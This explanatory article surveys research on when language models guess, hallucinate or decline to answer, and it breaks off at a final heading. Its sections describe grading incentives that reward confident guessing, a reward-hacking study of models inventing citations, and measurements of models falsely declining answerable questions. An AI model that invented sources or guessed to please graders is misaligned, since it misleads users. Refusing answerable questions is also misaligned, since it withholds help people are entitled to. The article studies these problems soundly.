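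A better test would fine-tune two models with different knowledge on equal numbers of "I don't know" replies, then compare them on questions that only one of them can answer. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test using labels from other models, but the number of "I don't know" replies changed along with the labels.

The replacement version of R-Tuning used 16 stock phrases for abstentions, including "I'm not sure", "There is no definitive answer" and "It is impossible to know". When Zhang and colleagues asked the model where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, it replied that it was impossible to know, although he died in Paris. The model was probably right not to guess, but it gave a false reason because its training had used the same phrases for facts that nobody knows and for facts that were known but that the model lacked.

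## When do rewards and grading push a model to guess, and when to decline?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example replies. In later training stages, the model writes its own replies and these are scored. Developers score the model again when they compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions. Whether declining improves the score depends on how "I don't know" is scored compared with a wrong answer.

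### Why a guess beats a blank

Suppose a test asks for the birthday of a real but obscure person. It gives 1 point for the right date and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" is certain to earn 0, while a date picked blindly has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. In general, if a model's best answer is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

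so answering beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues state this as a formal observation: under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer. They assume that a correct answer exists. No year is correct for the invented cartographer, so a guess about her earns the same 0 as a blank. But if the model gives even a small probability to her having existed, guessing still has the higher expected score.

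"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" can therefore score lower than an invented answer.

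### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target $t$ and scoring each reply as follows: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points from answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right expects to lose 0.2. At 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would move the break-even point to 67%.) Setting $t = 0$ gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

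This is Chow's rule with $t = 1 - c$. In the version by Kalai and colleagues in *Nature*, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0, which rewards the same choices. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses $1-t$ points and a wrong answer loses 1. The shop that counted each message passed to staff as 0.3 of an error was therefore using a confidence target of 0.70.

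Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. The newer suggestion is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an *open rubric*. If the penalty is hidden, no single policy suits every test. A model that answers whenever it is at least 50% confident is ideal for a penalty of 1, but it answers too rarely for a penalty of 0 and too often for a penalty of 9. Stating the penalty lets one model adjust to all three.

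### Rescoring OpenAI's comparison

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues' summary for OpenAI compares two of the company's models on it, and the figures make it easy to see what a penalty does:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
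| Points with a penalty of 1 ($t = 0.5$) | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 ($t = 0.75$) | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The ranking reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. Both models have negative scores under the two penalties, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher than either. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right only 46% of the time.

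For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a condition in which they told the models that there was no penalty and asked for a best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. About 62 extra answers per 100 questions produced only about 6 more correct ones, so GPT-5-mini had been declining mostly where it would have been wrong.

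They also tested whether scoring could change which methods a developer adopts. In February 2026 they added a simple check to four leading models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table gives the average score per question without and with the check.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy: without / with check | Stated penalty of 1: without / with check |
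|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers in all four models. A developer judging by accuracy alone would still reject it for every model, but would adopt it for all of them under the stated penalty.

### Is grading the main cause?

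A benchmark score doesn't change a model's parameters, and the OpenAI summary concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument is that scores shape models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, architectures and training methods. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test whether developers respond this way, for example by having the same model developed twice under different scoring rules. Their experiment shows only which method would score highest under each rule.

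Models that face the same benchmarks also differ widely in how often they abstain. Of two OpenAI models, o4-mini abstained on 1% of SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test about Arctic science, found an even wider range among eight recent models. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. A defender of the argument can reply that accuracy scoring lowers the scores of models that abstain, and that some developers accept the loss, which was two points on SimpleQA. Grading therefore pushes models toward guessing, but other choices by developers can easily outweigh that push.

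Better incentives also don't help much if a model misjudges its chance of being right. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero without the check. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Perhaps they would do better if their training had included such penalties, but then changing the evaluations alone wouldn't be enough.

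In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the effect of incentives from a lack of knowledge. The study tested twelve versions of open models, from base models to ones trained with reinforcement learning, on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Training after the base stage raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised this rate in the further-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

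Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting any data, that the increase would be largest where inventing a citation was most tempting. It wasn't. A model that has learned to follow instructions will also try harder to produce citations when someone asks for them, whether or not any reward favoured invented ones. Naboulsi's own verdict on whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. (Some of the studies below do this for abstention.)

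The proposed remedy also has a gap, because people who use a chat model rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be. A model could learn to abstain when a question includes a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with no stated rubric are closer to real use.

### Do raters and reward models prefer confident answers?

Preference training has no answer key, so its effect depends on what the raters like. If they prefer a confident guess to an honest "I don't know", the model will learn to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this bias. The paper cites earlier work for this claim and doesn't measure the bias.

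The evidence that automatic graders can miss errors is firmer. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had language models grade pairs of medical answers, one correct and one hallucinated, using a general-purpose list of criteria. When the hallucination was easy to spot, the grader Qwen3-14B scored the correct answer higher in 67.9% of pairs and the hallucinated one higher in 16.4%. When it was hard to spot, the grader scored the hallucinated answer higher in 46.7% of pairs and the correct one higher in 26.2%, with ties in the rest. The test didn't include abstentions, so it doesn't show how this grader would score "I don't know".

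A grader that misses errors weakens any penalty for guessing. Suppose developers want the model to answer only when its confidence is at least $t = 0.75$, but the grader accepts one wrong answer in five as correct. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then passes with probability $p + 0.2(1-p)$, which reaches 0.75 when $p$ is about 0.69. The model would learn to answer at about 69% confidence, and a worse grader would lower the threshold further.

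Naboulsi built a small preference model that used only surface features of citations, such as how many there were, and had no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the replies of further-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because those replies contained more citations. This shows how a grader that doesn't check sources could reward invented ones, but it isn't evidence that any developer's reward model works this way.

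Preference training can also make models more careful. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites several studies in which it reduced hallucinations, but Cheng's team used it to reduce false abstentions. The effect depends on which reply in each pair the raters or developers mark as better.

### What did AbstentionBench find?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, built the broadest test of whether models decline when they should. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and added three of their own, which together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made the new datasets by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems, which removed facts needed for the answer. Most of the datasets also contain answerable questions, to catch models that decline too often.

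The questions fall into six overlapping groups:

- The answer is unknown to anyone.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The user's intention is unclear.
- The context leaves out a necessary fact.

A user may leave out a fact the model needs, as in "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, so a good reply would ask for it.

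An automatic judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classified each reply as an abstention or not. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies from two models. *TIAR* (2026), which tests a training method on the same benchmark, reports 82.3% accuracy for the judge. Even at 88% accuracy, if the judge mislabeled abstentions and other replies at the same 12% rate, a model that abstained on 20% of questions would appear to abstain on about 27%. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The judge's definition of abstention also includes replies that express uncertainty or add caveats.

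Kirichenko and colleagues evaluated 20 models, mainly by recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on a medical set whose cases leave out details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model was consistently best. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. More accurate models tended to abstain more on the maths problems with deleted context, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

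A system prompt describing when to abstain made the models abstain more often when they should, without adding many wrong abstentions. So at least some of the failures came from the models' default behavior rather than an inability to recognize when to abstain.

### Which training stage makes the difference?

Kirichenko and colleagues compared training stages using Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The researchers tested the version built on the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

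Abstention improved through supervised fine-tuning and preference training for most kinds of question, but for questions with a missing fact it fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning and ended below the base model's level. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained too few such questions. That would fit the earlier findings that fine-tuned models mostly learned to decline the kinds of question declined in their training examples.

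The final stage, training with verifiable rewards, then made the model abstain less often. This is much like how the shop's classifier was trained, since every example has a correct output and none rewards declining. Results were consistent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, did worse still. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 with the instruction-tuned models they came from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention fell by 24% on average after reasoning training, and it fell even on the maths and science questions, where such training normally helps most. The models often made up the missing facts.

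Both of these models learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from other models, so the 24% drop doesn't measure the direct effect of a reward. But the worked solutions end in definite answers, and the models that wrote them were trained partly with rewards for correct answers. The Tülu 3 comparison is better evidence about rewards because it follows the same model through the training stage that uses rewards.

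Giving s1.1 more room to reason also didn't improve its abstention. As its limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed level on one maths dataset and got worse on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

All of these models are old by late 2026, and later studies have mostly used AbstentionBench to test new training methods on small models rather than to test the leading ones. The closest recent test of reasoning's effect, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), gave models 6,069 pairs of a picture and an instruction for a robot, to see whether they would abstain when appropriate. GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels, and model size made little difference within its family. That agrees with the older finding, but robot instructions are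 a narrow test. The rates in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* also differ widely, so 2026 models may not all have the same weakness.

### Rewarding models for declining

*TruthRL* (2025) changed the reward used in training. The binary version gives abstentions and wrong answers the same reward. The three-way version gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets a confidence target of 0.5. The training method, GRPO, samples several replies to the same question and makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average.

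Suppose a model gives four replies, three wrong and one "I don't know". The binary reward scores all four the same, so training doesn't make any of them more likely. The three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The four replies average −0.75, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely. Now suppose two replies are correct, one is wrong and one is "I don't know". Both rewards make "I don't know" less likely, because it scores below the average, which is 0.25 under the three-way reward. The binary reward can therefore discourage abstention but never encourage it, while the three-way reward encourages it when the model's answers are mostly wrong.

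The results matched this reasoning. Binary rewards quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while three-way rewards kept it at a meaningful level. As training continued with the three-way reward, abstention also became less common on questions where at least one sampled reply was correct. This is much better evidence for the effect of incentives than a comparison of leaderboards, because the researchers changed the reward themselves.

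Another approach has the model state its confidence as a number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = r - (q - r)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

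$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing its most likely answer and reporting its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration without reducing accuracy. RLCR doesn't teach a model to decline, but someone can apply a threshold to $q$, as the shop did with its classifier's top probability.

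### What does a reward for abstaining cost?

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, to decline questions that have no answer and to explain what is missing. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they used GRPO on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
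|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

The size of the penalty for a false abstention matters a great deal. Let $u$ be the probability that a question is unanswerable, $p$ the model's chance of getting it right if it is answerable, and $k$ the penalty. If the model can explain what is missing, abstaining has the higher expected reward when

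$$u > (1-u)(p + k)$$

For $p = 0.5$ and no penalty, the model should abstain once it is 33% sure that the question is unanswerable. A penalty of 1 raises this to 60%. Liang and colleagues tried several settings, with these results as percentages:

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: false abstentions | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
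| No penalty for false abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Penalty of 1 (final version) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

The original model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. The final version declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, while its rate of declining answerable ones rose by only 1.6 percentage points. But the version trained without any unanswerable questions had by far the highest accuracy and almost never declined a question, answerable or not, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it.

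The test questions came from the same datasets as some of the training examples, so the results probably overstate how well the method works. On a benchmark that wasn't used in training, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%, and false abstentions rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, did about as well without new training. Given five worked examples in its prompt, it declined 66.2% of the unanswerable questions in the main test, with 15.0% false abstentions.

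These rewards also don't teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a fact. If a question has an answer, a wrong guess loses no points, while "I don't know" loses one. The model would therefore still score best by guessing when asked for the birthday of a real but obscure person.

### Can a model spot the problem and answer anyway?

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, studied how models answer questions even after identifying that necessary information is missing, a failure AbstentionBench had also found in reasoning models. In one of their problems, a payphone charges 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, and the model has to find the cost of a 36-minute call without the rate for the first 16 minutes. Models often identify the missing rate in their reasoning, then assume one and calculate a price.

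They measured how often this happens in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on 404 unanswerable questions. An automatic judge first read only the question and the reasoning, and recorded whether the model had identified something missing, ambiguous or inconsistent. The model had done so in nearly four-fifths of cases, but in 42.7% of those it still gave an unsupported answer.

Their remedy uses no rewards and no labels. They made a frozen copy of the model and gave it a two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information was enough and otherwise abstain. Then they trained the original, without the instruction, to match the copy's predictions. For a question $x$, an instruction $c$ and a reply $y$ with $T$ tokens that the model in training has written, the loss is

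$$L = E\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy, $y_{<i}$ is the reply before token $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the first set of next-token probabilities is from the second. The loss is large at the points where the model would make up a rate and the instructed copy would stop. Li and Gu trained on the payphone problem alone, with ten updates and 32 sampled replies for each. The results for Qwen3-4B, in percentages, were:

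| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: false abstentions | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 90.3 | 0.6 | 74.8 |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0 | 0.9 | 76.7 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1 | 3.2 | 86.1 |

Training on a single problem, a payphone question with the rate missing, produced the most abstentions but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3.5 percentage points. The model also abstained more on questions about history and graduate-level science. The increase disappeared when Li and Gu trained on a version with the rate restored, so it came from the missing fact, not from practice with payphones. After training on the original version, the model answered in only 4.5% of the cases where it had identified a flaw in the question while reasoning, down from 42.7%.

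The 8-billion-parameter version improved by similar amounts. The 1.7-billion-parameter version did worse after training, declining 64.1% of unanswerable questions compared with 69.6% with the instruction alone. Longer training also gradually raised false abstentions on hard science questions, where Li and Gu think a gap in the model's knowledge can look like something missing from the question.

The method can only teach the model what the instructed copy already does. Li and Gu expect it to fail on subtle factual errors, where neither the model nor its copy detects any uncertainty. Nothing in the question about Marguerite Oldacre-Finch indicates that she never existed, whereas the payphone problem is visibly missing a number.

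## What happens inside a chat model when it answers or declines?

To decline the question about Marguerite Oldacre-Finch, a chat model needs some internal sign that it has no information about her, and that sign has to change the first words of its reply. Researchers look for the sign and its effect on the reply by recording the numbers a model computes as it reads a question, then changing some of them.

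Those numbers are the model's *activations*. A language model keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it, so the final vector is a running total. The logits for the next token come from that total. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite such a vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. Each direction is a *feature*, and researchers name it after the texts on which it is active. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction $d$ to a vector $x$ while the model runs:

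$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

If the reply changes, the direction can influence the reply, which a correlation alone wouldn't show.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma 2, a family of open Google models, for features that mark whether a model has information about something. They asked the base models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names.

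The features that best separated known from unknown names across all four kinds of name were in the middle layers. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The second feature was also active on "Wilson Brown", an ordinary-looking name for a player who doesn't exist, so it wasn't just detecting odd spellings.

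Base models rarely decline, so the researchers steered the chat version of the model to see whether these features affect declining. They used 100 questions about unknown names. When they increased the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter model, it declined almost all of them. It even declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Increasing the known-name feature made the model decline slightly less often and could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown.

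The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism. This would help explain Kang and colleagues' results, because if pretraining already provides a signal of unfamiliarity, fine-tuning only has to connect it to the right words.

The unknown-name feature also affects how the model recalls facts. In Gemma 2, early attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) gather information about a name at its last token. Later heads copy facts from there to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. These later heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. So a steered model might decline because the feature makes apologetic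 words more likely, because the facts never reach the end of the question, or both.

The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also strong, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations they changed. The experiment shows that this direction can control whether a model declines, but not how much influence it has in normal use.

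Recognising a name is also different from having the fact a question asks for. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the researchers found a separate feature that was active on text about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". Among questions the model went on to answer, the feature's level just before the reply distinguished right answers from wrong ones in about 73% of comparisons.

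### A signal that some models never use

A model can carry a familiarity signal without ever declining. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested chat models from four families on real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, mixed with invented ones. The study trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell real names from invented ones at the last token of the question. The table shows how often the probe gave a real name a higher score than an invented one, and how often each model declined:

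| Model | Probe ranks real above invented | Declined: real names | Declined: invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM 12B | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87% | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 86% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the probe's success may come from how the names look, because a classifier that saw only their letters reached 79%. But the signal doesn't determine whether a model declines. It was about as readable in Qwen3 as in Gemma, yet Qwen3 answered every question, usually wrongly. Whether Gemma declined also depended on the subject. It declined more than half of the questions about real people, but only 3% of those about real cities.

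Brzezinka then steered Gemma along a direction that separates well-known athletes from obscure and invented ones. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised the rate at which Gemma declined to answer about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and Gemma wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Pushes of the same size in random directions never made it decline, and strong ones ruined its text. So the signal can cause a model to decline if the model has learned to do so. The study didn't test whether the signal could make the other three models decline.

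Being able to detect an invented name from a model's activations doesn't guarantee being able to control how the model responds to it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examines the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model that Ferrando's team had steered. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones without error. Yet steering along the average difference between the two groups made the model invent more answers. Amplifying a feature for unfamiliar names up to 50 times didn't change how often it declined.

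That seems to contradict the result from Ferrando and colleagues, in which the model declined almost every question. But Galeone's team used a different feature, from layer 22 of 26, while the most effective ones in the earlier study were in the middle layers. A change that late may come after most of the computation that determines the reply. Galeone and colleagues also point out that many directions can separate real names from invented ones, and that most of them needn't affect the reply. A successful probe shows that information is present, but it is weak evidence that the model uses it.

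They also argue that this gap dates from pretraining. They built one direction from words that open cautious replies and another from words that open refusals, and the angle between the two was the same in the base model and the chat model. But they computed both directions from the model's output weights for short, hand-picked word lists that overlap. The result may reflect the choice of words more than how the model handles unfamiliar names.

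### "Can't answer" as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed account of how a production chat model declines to answer is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. The researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million features approximate the neurons of the original, so that they could trace which features activated or inhibited which others as the model produced the next token for a given prompt.

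One of the researchers' examples is Michael Batkin, a name Haiku has no information about. When they gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "pickleball". When they asked it in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

In the chat version, sport-related features push the model towards naming a sport. Meanwhile, features active on almost any user message activate a group of "can't answer" features. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. That group outweighs the sport features, and the reply begins with "I apologize".

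When the question is about Michael Jordan, the model recognises the name, which activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, so the model answers "Basketball". On this account, the chat model declines by default, and recognising something overrides that default. The shop's classifier, by contrast, returns a label unless someone adds a rule to stop it.

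The researchers then tested the account by changing features in the original model:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Increase "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Decrease "known answer" | Sometimes replies with a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Increase "unknown name" | Not enough to make it decline |
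| A paper by Josh Batson | Increase "known answer" | Invents an answer instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly decrease "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit, but the third doesn't. If "unknown name" features feed the "can't answer" group, increasing them should have made the model more likely to decline. Perhaps recognition of Jordan was too strong to overcome, or perhaps the traced connections are only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, partly because they had to change features by large amounts to get interesting effects.

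The Karpathy example shows how the mechanism can produce an invented answer. When asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't co-write. His name weakly activated the "known" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" group even though the model couldn't name a paper of his. The name of Batson, a less well-known researcher, didn't activate those features, and the model declined. Recognizing a name is apparently enough to make the model answer, even when it lacks the fact. If so, obscure questions about famous people should be especially likely to get invented answers.

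The study is best read as evidence only that this mechanism exists in one model and operates on some questions. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The replacement model copies the original imperfectly. It also takes the original's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain them, even though Ferrando and colleagues found that familiarity acts partly through attention.

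### Measuring the choice before the first word

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested more models and questions with a simpler measure. They divided the vocabulary into two sets. The abstention set $\mathcal{A}$ has 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "I", "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "Unknown". The commitment set $\mathcal{C}$ has every other token. After the model has read a question $x$, and before it writes anything, its *commit-abstain margin* is the highest logit in one set minus the highest logit in the other:

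$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

If the margin is positive, the most probable first token begins an answer, and if it is negative, that token begins an abstention.

In the earlier cartographer example, the base model gave "18" a probability of 0.5 and "I" a probability of 0.02. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin was $\ln 25$, or about 3.2. If fine-tuning raised "I" to 0.9 and lowered "18" to 0.05, the margin would be about −2.9.

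This resembles BERT's "no answer" score for SQuAD 2.0 with the threshold $\tau$ set to zero. BERT's designers built that score, but Nguyen's team had to work out which ordinary words serve the same purpose.

The first token doesn't always show whether the model will answer, since "I" can also begin "I think it was 1891". But the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or declined in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began with an answer and then changed course.

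The researchers measured the margin in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used three benchmarks, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table averages their results over the ten models. The third column shows the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one.

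| Benchmark | Why a question has no answer | AUROC | Unanswerable, but margin favours answering | Answerable, but margin favours abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows it | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The paragraph doesn't contain it | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A necessary document is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| Average | | 0.811 | 27% | 29% |

The margin therefore helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but 27% of the unanswerable ones still fell on the answering side. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) to 41% for Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters).

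Nguyen and colleagues focus on these false commitments, but false abstentions were slightly more common. The models ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones best on MuSiQue, but they still leaned towards declining 42% of the answerable ones because their threshold of zero was in the wrong place for that benchmark. A designer who could move the threshold, as BERT's designers could, would get better decisions from the same scores.

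### Where does the margin come from?

Because each layer adds to a running total, it is possible to split the margin into contributions from the model's parts:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

Here $v_k(x)$ is the contribution of part $k$, which is either an attention head or one of the blocks of neurons between attention layers, and $\kappa(x)$ covers what is left over. A positive contribution favours answering. (The split is approximate, because the model rescales the total before computing logits, and the researchers held that rescaling fixed.)

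They followed these contributions through the layers for unanswerable questions. The contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When it abstained, the total then fell sharply below zero. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the drop that followed was too small to reverse it.

To find which parts matter most, the researchers gave each candidate part a gate that could reduce its output to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then trained the gates twice more, once with pressure to open them all and once with pressure to close them all. A part counted as important if its gate resisted the pressure. These parts, the "Commit-Abstain Circuit", made up between 2% and 12% of each model, with a median of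 5.2%.

The paper calls a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if it stayed closed under pressure to open. These names are misleading. The commitment-promoting parts tended to be in earlier layers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for an early push and a late, weak correction. For example, a part might contribute nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones. It would make abstaining more likely exactly when the model should abstain, so training would keep its gate open and the method would label it commitment-promoting. The paper gives the reverse case, a part that contributes about +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It always makes answering more likely, but it counts as abstention-promoting.

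This probably explains why removing the commitment-promoting parts made the models answer more often, when it should have made them abstain more. 31.7% of all decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The AUROC also fell by 0.17 on average, so those parts seem to contribute much of the models' ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. However, amplifying each group by up to three times did shift decisions in the direction its name suggests. The layer-by-layer totals are better evidence for the early push towards answering, because they don't depend on the labels.

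Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to decide from the contributions whether the model should answer. It made the right choice on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut false abstentions from 32.0% of answerable questions to 12.7%. A similar network that used randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit got only 69.4% right, so the gain didn't come just from a better threshold. The model apparently loses some of the information about answerability when it adds all the contributions together.

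These findings concern questions that have no answer. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, which make up most of what people call hallucination.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

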